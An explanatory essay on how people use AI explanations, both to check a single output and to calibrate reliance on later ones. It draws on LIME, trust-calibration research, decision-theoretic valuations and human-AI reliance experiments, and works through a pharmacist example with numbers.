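# AI Explanations as Guides to Future Reliance and as Checks on Current Outputs

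## Two uses of an AI explanation

An explanation of an AI output is anything presented with the output to account for why the system produced it or why it is right. It can be a list of the symptoms that counted towards a diagnosis, a similar past case, or a few paragraphs of reasoning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes how designers of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s already tried to put their programs' internal goals and strategies into words. Machine learning made the need for explanations more pressing, because nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from a neural network as they can from a short list of rules.

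A pharmacist might use an AI system to help her review prescriptions. Suppose the system advises her to dispense ibuprofen to a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, and gives the dose and the patient's age and healthy kidneys as its reasons. She notices that the explanation leaves out the patient's other medicines. She considers the combination herself, recalls that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and rejects the advice. The omission also suggests that the system ignores drug interactions, so she should not rely on it for later prescriptions that involve them, though it may still be good at doses.

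When she turns down the advice, she is using the explanation for checking, which means deciding whether to accept, reject or correct the current output. When she draws a conclusion about later prescriptions, she is using it for calibrating, which means revising beliefs about where the system will be right or wrong in future. Those beliefs are part of a person's mental model of the system, which includes everything they believe about how it behaves. Checking can help only with the current output, while calibrating helps only if more cases come and the person recognises the ones to which the lesson applies.

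The pharmacist's explanation served both uses, but many explanations serve only one. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe a program that determines whether a maze has a way out and supports a "yes" by drawing the path. A reader can check the answer by following the path to see whether it crosses a wall. The path doesn't help the reader predict which other mazes the program would get wrong, so it is useful only for checking.

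*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example of the reverse case, a classifier built to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. An explanation of its label for one post showed that it relied on words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation is little help in deciding whether this post is about atheism, and the label may well be right, but it is a great help in predicting that the classifier will do badly on text from other sources.

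An explanation can also fail at both uses. If the pharmacist's system had written that the prescription "suits the patient's condition and follows usual practice", the same sentence could have been attached to every prescription the system approved, so she could not have used it to judge this one or learned anything from it about the next.

### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues made nearly the same distinction in 2016, between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. Their paper introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which became one of the standard ways to explain a classifier.

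LIME treats the classifier as a black box. To explain the label on a text, it makes many copies of the text with some words removed at random and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original and allowing only a small number of words into the model. The weights on those words are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

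L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the classifier, π measures closeness to the original text, L is how badly *g* matches *f* in that neighbourhood, and Ω is how complicated *g* is.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing a single LIME explanation to help someone decide whether to trust a prediction. In their example, a model predicts flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this with what she knows and decide whether to accept the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing a set of explained predictions to help someone decide whether to trust the model itself. An algorithm picks cases that represent the model's behaviour without repeating each other. Several are needed because each LIME explanation is accurate only for inputs similar to the one it explains. A word that matters a lot for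 one text and its close variants may not matter for another, so a single explanation is weak evidence about cases that look different.

Their "trusting a model" mostly concerns people who are choosing or releasing one. The pharmacist already has the system, so she faces the more specific problem of knowing when to rely on it. Older work on automation has better vocabulary for that problem.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

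*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people deal with autopilots, process controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trust does not always lead to reliance, since an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

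People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. Lee and See call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. Researchers who study AI advice usually use the terms overreliance, for accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance, for rejecting right ones.

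Lee and See then describe three ways in which trust can match or fail to match what a system can do:

- **Calibration** is how well the level of trust corresponds to the system's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. Someone who trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a mediocre one has poor resolution.
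- **Specificity** is how far trust attaches to particular parts or moments. With high functional specificity, a person trusts a system's separate functions separately. With high temporal specificity, trust moves as the capability changes from one moment or situation to another.

The pharmacist's lesson about interactions gives her trust more functional specificity, which is worth having even if her overall level of trust hardly changes. Fok and Weld give an everyday example. A camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but errs in unusual scenes such as snowy landscapes, where experienced photographers override it. A beginner who knows only that it usually works may be right about its average accuracy and still get every snow picture wrong. Calibrated trust therefore has to match both how often the system is right and in which cases.

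Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the same point about explainable AI, arguing that people's judgments should track the system's actual capability.

Explanations are only one source of such judgments. Lee and See list three kinds of information that people base their trust on: how the automation has performed, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. An explanation like the one the pharmacist read describes process. Information about performance comes from ground-truth feedback, which means learning after a decision whether the system's output was correct. A person who gets plenty of this feedback can become well calibrated without reading any explanations.

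Some explanations supply the feedback themselves. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a model of people who check an AI's verdicts on claims, in which every explanation reveals whether the verdict was right. The reader starts from a stated reliability, and this statement counts for as much as κ observed verdicts. After *n* verdicts, of which *m* proved right,

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + *m*) / (κ + *n*)

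With a stated reliability of 90% and κ = 10, a reader who then finds 6 of 10 verdicts correct would estimate the system's reliability at 75%. Each explanation in this model serves both uses, since it settles the current case and changes what the reader expects of the next. But the estimate is a single number for the whole system, so it can improve calibration in Lee and See's sense without changing specificity.

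The word "calibration" causes some confusion in this literature because a paper with the word in its title may contain nothing about later cases. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats trust calibration as happening "at a prediction specific level", which is close to the checking use.

"Appropriate reliance" is also ambiguous. Many researchers call reliance appropriate when a person accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it makes good judgment depend on luck. A patient who went to the best doctor in the world and had a bad outcome did not choose badly. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept the output when the system can be expected to outperform them. The objection seems right, and it makes the calibrating use more important, because people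 need a basis for that expectation. Most experiments nonetheless score by outcome, which is easier to measure.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature highlights mark the parts of an input that most influenced the output, as LIME does with words. They can be coarse or fine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example about the Rodney King riots. Highlights on single words might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA", leaving the reader to guess how they are related. Highlights on pairs of phrases can show the connection by linking "the most populous county in the USA" in one part of the input to "Los Angeles County" in another.

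Example-based explanations show other cases instead, such as the images most similar to the one the system has just classified, along with their labels.

A system produces a post-hoc explanation after the answer, to account for it or defend it. LIME's highlights are post-hoc, but with language models the term usually refers to text. In what Sun calls predict-then-explain, the model produces an answer from the input, then an explanation from both the input and the answer. This process does not ensure that the explanation reflects what led to the answer.

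Chain-of-thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. The model generates the answer from both the input and this text, so the text can influence the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation. Sun cautions that the text may still be a rationalisation of an answer that other factors determined.

Users of the leading commercial models mostly do not see this text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation that covers Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain-of-thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but this is off by default on newer models. OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models such as GPT-6.2 Astra states that the reasoning is not visible through the company's programming interface. Models with openly released weights do expose the raw text, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain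 of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers to show end users a summary instead, because the raw version may contain harmful content or reveal hidden instructions. Ordinary users therefore often read one model's summary of another model's reasoning, and the summary can omit or distort things that the original got right.

Most of these are local explanations, which concern a single output. A global explanation describes the system as a whole. Local explanations correspond only loosely to checking, and global ones to calibrating, because a local explanation can also help with calibrating. For example, the explanation of one post revealed a general problem with the newsgroup classifier.

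### Faithfulness, plausibility and verifiability

Suppose a question-answering system reads an encyclopedia article and answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, using a crude rule that picks the first place name after the word "born". Three explanations could accompany this answer.

One explanation quotes the article's sentence that gives Ulm as the birthplace. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can see at once that the answer is correct. Verifiability is the degree to which an explanation lets a reader check the answer, and this explanation has high verifiability. Verifiability can be one-sided. Fok and Weld point out that in the maze example, a path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit.

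Another explanation is that Einstein came from a Swabian family and that Ulm is an old Swabian city. This sounds informed, but it would support Stuttgart about as well, and it has nothing to do with how the system got its answer. The explanation is plausible, which means that it seems convincing to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model is correct and whether or not the explanation is true to the model.

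The last explanation states the rule about the word "born". It gives little support for Ulm and may lower the reader's confidence, but it is the only one of the three with high faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The explanation also lets the reader predict that the system will wrongly answer Paris when given an article on someone "born to a Paris family in Lyon". Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a system's outputs on other inputs after reading an explanation, and it bears directly on the calibrating use.

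The quotation from the encyclopedia is a good argument for the answer, but it is not faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) takes its definition of faithfulness from the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, who warns against confusing a correct argument with a faithful explanation, because a correct argument for an answer exists independently of how any model arrived at it. Fok and Weld think the calibrating use needs faithfulness more than the checking use does, but this is disputed.

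Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept answers with highlighted words and reject those with highlighted punctuation. They would make fewer mistakes, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider perfect faithfulness unattainable, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so they ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is on particular tasks and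 inputs.

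## What decision theory says an explanation is worth

In decision theory, an explanation is information, and its worth is how much it can improve decisions. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the approach with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for leaving it at home on a rainy day, 50 for carrying it on a dry day, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Someone who knows only this should leave the umbrella at home, because that loses 30 points a day on average, while always carrying it would lose 35.

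Now suppose she can look at the sky. Half of all days are cloudy, and it rains on 50% of cloudy days and 10% of clear ones. If she carries the umbrella only on cloudy days, she loses an average of 25 points on cloudy days and 10 on clear days, or 17.5 overall. Seeing the sky is therefore worth 12.5 points a day. A friend's remark that the sky is grey is worth nothing to her, even though it is true, because she can already see the clouds.

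### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this reasoning to explanations of AI outputs. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) had set out an earlier version under the same title. They ask researchers to begin by specifying a decision task, which has several parts:

- the actions a person can choose between, such as dispensing a drug or withholding it
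- the state, which is the fact that matters and that she doesn't know when she acts, such as whether the drug is safe for this patient
- a score for every combination of action and state
- the signal, which is everything she observes before acting, including the input, the AI's prediction and any explanation
- the joint distribution, which gives how often each signal occurs together with each state

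Leaving part of the decision problem vague can ruin an experiment. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman complains that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then grade them by another. A participant who does well on the task as she understood it can then appear to have done badly.

The framework compares people with an ideal agent, who knows the joint distribution, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks the action with the highest expected score. If *V* is the signal, *a* an action, ω the state and *u* the score, the ideal agent's average score is the rational benchmark:

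R(*V*) = E<sub>*v*</sub> [ max<sub>*a*</sub> E( *u*(*a*, ω) | *V* = *v* ) ]

With no signal, the ideal agent can only choose the single action with the best average score. That score is R(∅), which was −30 in the umbrella example.

Hullman and colleagues use the benchmark to define what they call the theoretic value of an explanation, R(*X*) − R(∅), where *X* is the input. In their example, an estate agent estimates what houses will sell for. Knowing a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material reduces the ideal agent's average percentage error by 24.2 points. The explanation doesn't appear in the formula because the explanations they have in mind can only help people extract what the input already contains, so the input sets the limit. Hullman describes this upper bound as a property of the task, not of the explanation method. If the bound is low, the task is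 poorly suited to testing any kind of explanation.

The potential human-complementary value accounts for what people can already do. It is R(*H*, *X*) − R(*H*), where *H* is the person's unaided judgement. For the house prices it is 9 points, much less than 24.2, because the human estimates already reflect much of the information in the features. The definition assumes that any information people use will show up in their judgements. Guo, Wu and colleagues used a similar quantity to build an explanation method. It modifies SHAP, a standard technique that divides a prediction among the input features, to highlight information that people's judgements miss. In their crowdsourced experiment, adding these highlights to ordinary SHAP explanations reduced error more than ordinary SHAP alone.

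The behavioural value is the difference, measured in an experiment, between the average score of people who see the explanation and that of people who see everything except the explanation. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by taking the same action every time. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates theory from behaviour in the same way, because people may give AI advice more or less weight than it deserves.

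### Why an ideal agent gains nothing

The framework's most surprising result is Proposition 1. Let *Ŷ* be the AI's prediction and *Z* an explanation computed from the input and the prediction. Then

R(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = R(*X*, *Ŷ*)

In words, an ideal agent who already has the input and the prediction does no better with the explanation.

Having the explanation cannot hurt the ideal agent, who can always ignore it. It cannot help either, because an agent without the explanation can compute it from the input and prediction, then follow any strategy that uses it, such as "accept unless the explanation mentions age". Both agents can therefore reach the same best score. Hullman and colleagues prove this formally with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. They call the explanation a "garbling" of the input and prediction, meaning a processed version that, like the friend's remark about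 the grey sky, can lose information but never add any.

The proposition leaves open whether explanations help real people. Its argument applies equally to the AI's prediction, which is also computed from the input, so an ideal agent with the input has no use for the AI at all. Real people gain from AI advice because they fall short of this ideal, and Hullman and colleagues describe ways explanations could help them for the same reason. An explanation may be easier to digest than the full input. It may also help someone who knows the relevant facts but doesn't act on them consistently, because she can compare it with her own idea of how the features relate to the answer and so judge whether the prediction is likely to be correct.

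This is a good account of the checking use. The pharmacist had the list of the patient's medicines all along, and a perfect reasoner would have spotted the warfarin without help. The explanation helped her because its omission of warfarin drew her attention to a drug she might have overlooked. She also needed to know that ibuprofen and warfarin interact. According to Hullman and colleagues, a person with no idea how the features relate to the truth has no grounds for judging the prediction or the explanation, and can benefit only if the explanation directly conveys something about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

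### What a real user does not know

The ideal agent knows the joint distribution of inputs, predictions and truth, so it knows how often the system is right on every kind of input. An ideal pharmacist would know from the start that the system does badly on drug interactions, so she would have nothing to calibrate. Explanations can help with calibration only when the agent lacks this knowledge. Guo, Ustun and Hullman do not draw conclusions about that case, so those given here are inferred from the proof.

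The proof assumed that the agent could compute the explanation from the input and the prediction, but a real user usually can't. LIME's highlights, for example, depend on how the classifier treats altered copies of the text that the user has never seen. She could reproduce the highlights only if she already knew how the classifier behaves, so they can give her evidence about it. That evidence is useful mostly for later decisions, which a task with only one decision leaves out.

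The framework can handle this if the state is a fact about the system. Hullman and colleagues give the example of an auditor deciding whether a language model was trained on toxic comments. The auditor sees a prompt, the model's continuation and descriptions of patterns in the model's internal activity. If two models could produce the same continuation with different internal patterns, the explanation could help even an auditor who reasoned perfectly to tell them apart.

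Bayesian Teaching is a separate approach that starts from what the user doesn't know. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes it as communication between a teacher, who selects an explanation, and a learner, who uses it to update beliefs about the AI. A good explanation brings those beliefs closer to the system's real behaviour. The learner's initial beliefs therefore matter. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), people began by assuming that an image classifier would judge as they did.

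Knowing how a system behaves is still different from knowing where it is wrong. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves that an explanation derived from the model alone can help people predict the model's output. It also proves that once people can see the output, such an explanation cannot help them recognise the model's errors on that case unless they bring some knowledge of the task. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and is shown that a topic classifier relies on the word "basketball". The alien learns that the classifier associates this string with the sports category, but cannot tell whether it should.

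The same limit seems to apply to calibrating. The explanation suggested to the pharmacist that the system ignores other medicines, and she knew from her training that this would matter when drugs interact. A customer who read the same explanation might learn just as much about the system without learning when to distrust it. Chen and colleagues suggest including information about errors in the explanation, for instance that the model is 90% accurate when it relies on a particular word.

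Chain-of-thought fits Proposition 1 less well than LIME. The proof assumes that the input and the answer determine the explanation, but a language model usually samples its chain-of-thought, so two runs on the same question can reach the same answer through different text. The differences can be informative. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared chains for the same question and found that shorter ones were more often right, and that the share of steps belonging to failed attempts predicted correctness better than length did. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that the model's uncertainty over the course of a chain also predicts whether the final answer is correct, although a reader of the text would not see these measurements.

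An ideal agent would still gain nothing from a chain that drew only on the question and on chance, because the agent has already worked out everything the question implies, and the random choices in sampling are unrelated to the truth. A person who can't solve the problem could learn something from the chain about whether to accept the answer. If the model searched the web while it reasoned, the chain might contain facts that even the ideal agent lacked.

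### The pharmacist's next hundred prescriptions

A worked example shows how much calibrating could be worth. Suppose 20 of the pharmacist's next 100 prescriptions involve drug interactions. The system is right on 30% of these and on 80% of the others. When the pharmacist decides alone, she is right on 60% of each kind. For simplicity, she either accepts the system's advice or ignores it and decides alone.

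| What she does | Right on the 20 interaction cases | Right on the 80 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides everything herself | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Accepts all the advice | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Decides the 20 interaction cases herself | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| Decides 20 of the other cases herself | 6 | 60 | 66 |

If she doesn't know about the weakness, her best policy is to accept everything, which gives 70 correct decisions. A faithful explanation that leads her to rely on her own judgement for interactions raises the total to 76. Suppose instead that an unfaithful explanation convinces her that the system is bad at children's doses, when it is as good at those as at anything else outside interactions. If 20 of the other prescriptions are for children, she rejects good advice on them and makes only 66 correct decisions, fewer than if she had read no explanation.

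An ideal agent with the same two options would score 76 without any explanation, since it would know the system's accuracy on each kind of prescription. The faithful explanation is worth 6 correct decisions to the pharmacist because it supplies knowledge that the ideal agent is assumed to have.

In general, if a lesson leads someone to stop accepting advice on *n* later cases, the number of extra correct decisions is

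*n* × (her accuracy on those cases − the system's accuracy on those cases)

Here that is 20 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 6 for the faithful explanation and 20 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −4 for the unfaithful one. By the same formula, discovering a weakness is not always useful. If the system were right on 65% of interaction cases, it would still do worse there than elsewhere, but she should keep accepting its advice because it would be more accurate than her own judgement.

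The benefit also depends on how widely she applies the lesson. If she distrusts the system whenever a patient takes any other medicine, that could cover the 20 interaction cases and 20 more in which the medicines don't interact. She would gain 6 in the first group and lose 4 in the second, reducing the benefit from 6 to 2.

This benefit does not depend on the prescription that taught her the lesson. Suppose the revealing explanation came with correct advice for a patient who takes no other medicines, and she would have accepted that advice anyway. The explanation then has no value for checking, because it does not change her decision. An experiment that scored only this decision would find no benefit, even though the explanation could add 6 correct decisions over the next 100.

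### Learning from outcomes instead

The pharmacist might also discover the weakness from ground-truth feedback, without explanations. The standard model of this kind of learning is the Beta–Bernoulli rule, which has the same arithmetic as the formula in *Verification Learning Theory*. "Bernoulli" refers to outcomes that can go only two ways, here right or wrong, and "Beta" to the probability distribution that represents her uncertainty about the system's accuracy. After some number of right answers (successes) and wrong ones (failures), her estimate of that accuracy is

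posterior mean = (*S* · *p*<sub>0</sub> + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures)

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is her initial estimate and *S*, like κ in that formula, is the number of observed cases it counts for. With *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.8 and *S* = 10, she starts as if she had already seen the system get 8 answers right and 2 wrong. One more right answer would raise her estimate to about 82%, and one wrong answer would lower it to about 73%.

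Researchers can estimate *S* by asking people about hypothetical outcomes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong. The further apart the two replies, the smaller the *S*. They compared participants' stated beliefs with the rule and found that the beliefs moved only about half as far as it prescribes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, sets *S* to 10 for many of the participants whose replies did not yield a usable estimate.

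Suppose the pharmacist keeps a separate tally for interaction cases, starting from *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.8 and *S* = 10. She should stop accepting the system's advice on them once her estimate of its accuracy falls below 0.6, her own accuracy. If the system is right on exactly 30% of them, her estimate after *n* cases is (8 + 0.3*n*) / (10 + *n*), which falls below 0.6 when *n* exceeds 6.7. She therefore needs about 7 interaction cases, or about 35 prescriptions, since interaction cases are a fifth of her work. It could take longer, because after 7 interaction cases there is still about a one in three chance that the system has been right often enough to keep her estimate above 0.6.

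On the first 7 interaction cases, she accepts advice that is right 30% of the time when she could have been right 60% of the time, so she gets about 2 fewer right. Over 100 prescriptions she would get about 74 right, compared with 76 if she had learned from a faithful explanation at the start not to rely on that advice, and 70 if she had never learned it. So for someone who gets prompt feedback and keeps the right tally, the explanation adds about 2 correct decisions in total.

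But she has to know to track advice about interactions separately. If she records only whether the system was right, her estimate will drift from 80% towards the overall average of 70% and stay there. It will never fall below 60%, so she will keep accepting bad advice about interactions however much feedback she gets. An explanation that suggested counting these cases separately would then add 6 correct decisions in every 100 for as long as she used the system. This may be the strongest theoretical argument for the calibrating use, because outcomes can reveal how often a system fails in a category only if someone has thought to count that category separately.

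Explanations are also worth more when feedback is scarce. If interactions came up in only one prescription in 50, the pharmacist would need about 350 prescriptions to see 7 of them. She would also need about 350 if interactions were as common as before but she learned the outcome of only one prescription in ten. She may never hear, for example, whether a patient later had a bleed.

### What the example leaves out

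Explanations take time to read. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations caused large swings in how long people took over each decision without making them more accurate on average. Someone who uses explanations to check outputs has to read one for every case she checks, whereas a lesson about the system can stay useful after a single reading. But a reader can't tell in advance which explanation will contain such a lesson, and may have to read many that teach her nothing.

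The example also treats every mistake as equally harmful. If a mistake about an interaction were five times as harmful as any other, the 6 extra correct decisions would be worth 30 ordinary ones. Some things are hard to put into a score. A commenter on Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation were that the physics department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would count as harmful under a score based only on regret, even though it gave them information they had good reason to care about. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision task misses part of what matters.

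The Beta–Bernoulli rule assumes that a system's accuracy stays the same, but systems change. Suppose the pharmacist has seen 100 interaction cases, with the system right on 30, and an update then raises its accuracy on them to 80%. Because the rule gives old outcomes the same weight as new ones, she would need about 140 more interaction cases before her estimate rose back above 60%. Lessons from explanations also go out of date. If she kept deciding these cases herself after the update, she would make 4 fewer correct decisions in every 100 prescriptions.

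Finally, the pharmacist may reasonably doubt that the explanation is faithful. Suppose she thinks it has probability *q* of having identified the real weakness, and that otherwise it has led her to distrust 20 cases the system handles well. Acting on it would gain her 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*) correct decisions on average, which is positive when *q* is above 40%. So she can benefit from explanations that are wrong more often than right, if the weaknesses they reveal are serious enough.

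Feedback makes it safer to act on a doubtful explanation. Suppose a misleading explanation lowers her estimate for children's doses to 50%, still with *S* = 10, and she starts deciding those cases herself but still finds out whether the system was right. If the system is 80% accurate, her estimate would rise back above 60% after 6 cases. She would lose about one correct decision in total, whereas without feedback she would lose 4 in every 100 prescriptions.

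## Experiments on single decisions

Most experiments on AI explanations study single decisions. A participant sees a case, such as a hotel review that may be fake, and an AI system's verdict on it. Some randomly chosen participants also see an explanation. Everyone then gives a final answer, and the researchers compare the groups. Because of the random assignment, this is a good way to test whether explanations help people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones.

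People can agree with a system's advice without relying on it, so how often they agree when it is right and when it is wrong does not directly measure reliance. If the pharmacist had already decided to withhold the ibuprofen before the system advised her to, she would agree with the advice even though it had not affected her decision.

### Switching and staying

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get around this by asking for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two rates:

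- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the advice. A low rate means underreliance.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the first answer. A low rate means overreliance.

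Suppose the pharmacist decides whether to dispense or withhold each of 100 prescriptions. Without advice, she is right on 60, and the system is right on 70. The table shows how many she gets right after seeing the system's advice, with and without explanations.

| Her first answer | Advice | Prescriptions | Right in the end, advice only | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
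| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **73** | **73** |

With advice only, her relative AI reliance is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The explanations make her more willing to switch whether the advice is right or wrong, so the rates become 80% and 45%. She still gets 73 answers right. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show no effect, even though she now gives up 11 right answers for wrong advice instead of 5.

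The total of 73 is better than either she or the system could achieve alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, and Schemmer and colleagues describe reliance as appropriate only when people reach that level.

In their own experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only a classifier's verdicts, and the other also saw LIME highlights on the words that had influenced each verdict. When their first answer was wrong and the classifier was right, people with highlights switched to the correct answer in 38.9% of cases, compared with 29.6% for people without them. When their first answer was right and the classifier was wrong, people with highlights kept their answer in 69.5% of cases, compared with 71.9% for people without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

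Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people compliant, since compliance would also have lowered the second rate. The evidence for this is thin, because the rise in switching was borderline significant and an experiment of this size could miss a modest fall in the second rate. Final accuracy was 56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without, not a significant difference, and the participants did not achieve complementary performance.

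*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared several kinds of explanation with advice alone. The study had 274 participants and also recorded their answers before and after the advice. No form of reliance improved when the advice came with feature highlights, examples, or both. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the system's predictions easier to interpret.

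Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may change what they do. In many jobs, people see the advice before they have formed a view, and Fok and Weld note that explanations can then anchor them to the system's answer. Experiments with the two-step design may therefore measure less overreliance than there would be in practice.

### The cost of checking

Early experiments mostly used classifiers and feature highlights. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's 2020 study of confidence and explanation, people predicted others' incomes with a model's help. When they saw the model's confidence, they relied on it more when it was more confident. Their decisions did not become more accurate, because they couldn't tell right predictions from wrong ones at the same level of confidence. Local explanations improved neither accuracy nor the match between trust and confidence.

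Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, including judging the sentiment of reviews and answering logic questions. Explanations, even those written by humans, made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. People and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but this was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score.

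In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suspected that people in such experiments were making a reasonable choice. They reasoned that if reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip both and accept the AI's answer. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

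In small and medium mazes, the path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. It reduced overreliance in large mazes, which are slow to solve but where a path is still fairly quick to follow. When the explanation instead listed the moves in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

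These results show that explanations don't always cause overreliance. But the mazes were unusually favourable, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake in its explanation, whereas a diagnosis can be wrong even when the explanation highlights sensible symptoms.

Fok and Weld generalise from such cases, arguing that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The AI does not have to be accurate. Suppose someone can classify 80% of images correctly, while an AI is right on only 10% but gives explanations that reveal exactly when it is right. She can accept those answers and classify the rest herself, which makes her right on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the images.

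Feature highlights rarely allow this, because the system may be wrong for a plausible reason. For example, it may classify a film review as positive and highlight praise for the special effects, though the reviewer later calls the film terrible. The system may also be right for a bad reason, so someone who rejected the newsgroup classifier's label because it relied on the word "Posting" would often be rejecting a correct label. Someone who avoided that mistake would still have to work out the answer from scratch.

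Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 earlier results. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five of these and not in the other 24. People achieved complementary performance in all five, but in only three of the 24. In those three, which include Bansal's two tasks, people also achieved it without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the results themselves after the outcomes were known, and it is often debatable whether an explanation allows verification.

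### Pooled results

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23). On tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, the difference from the better of people or AI alone was −0.27.

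Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, an AI was right on 73% of hotel reviews and people on 55%, and together they reached 69%. On bird photographs, the AI was also right on 73%, but people were right on 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits Fok and Weld's view, since someone who knows birds can verify an answer that a novice has to trust without checking.

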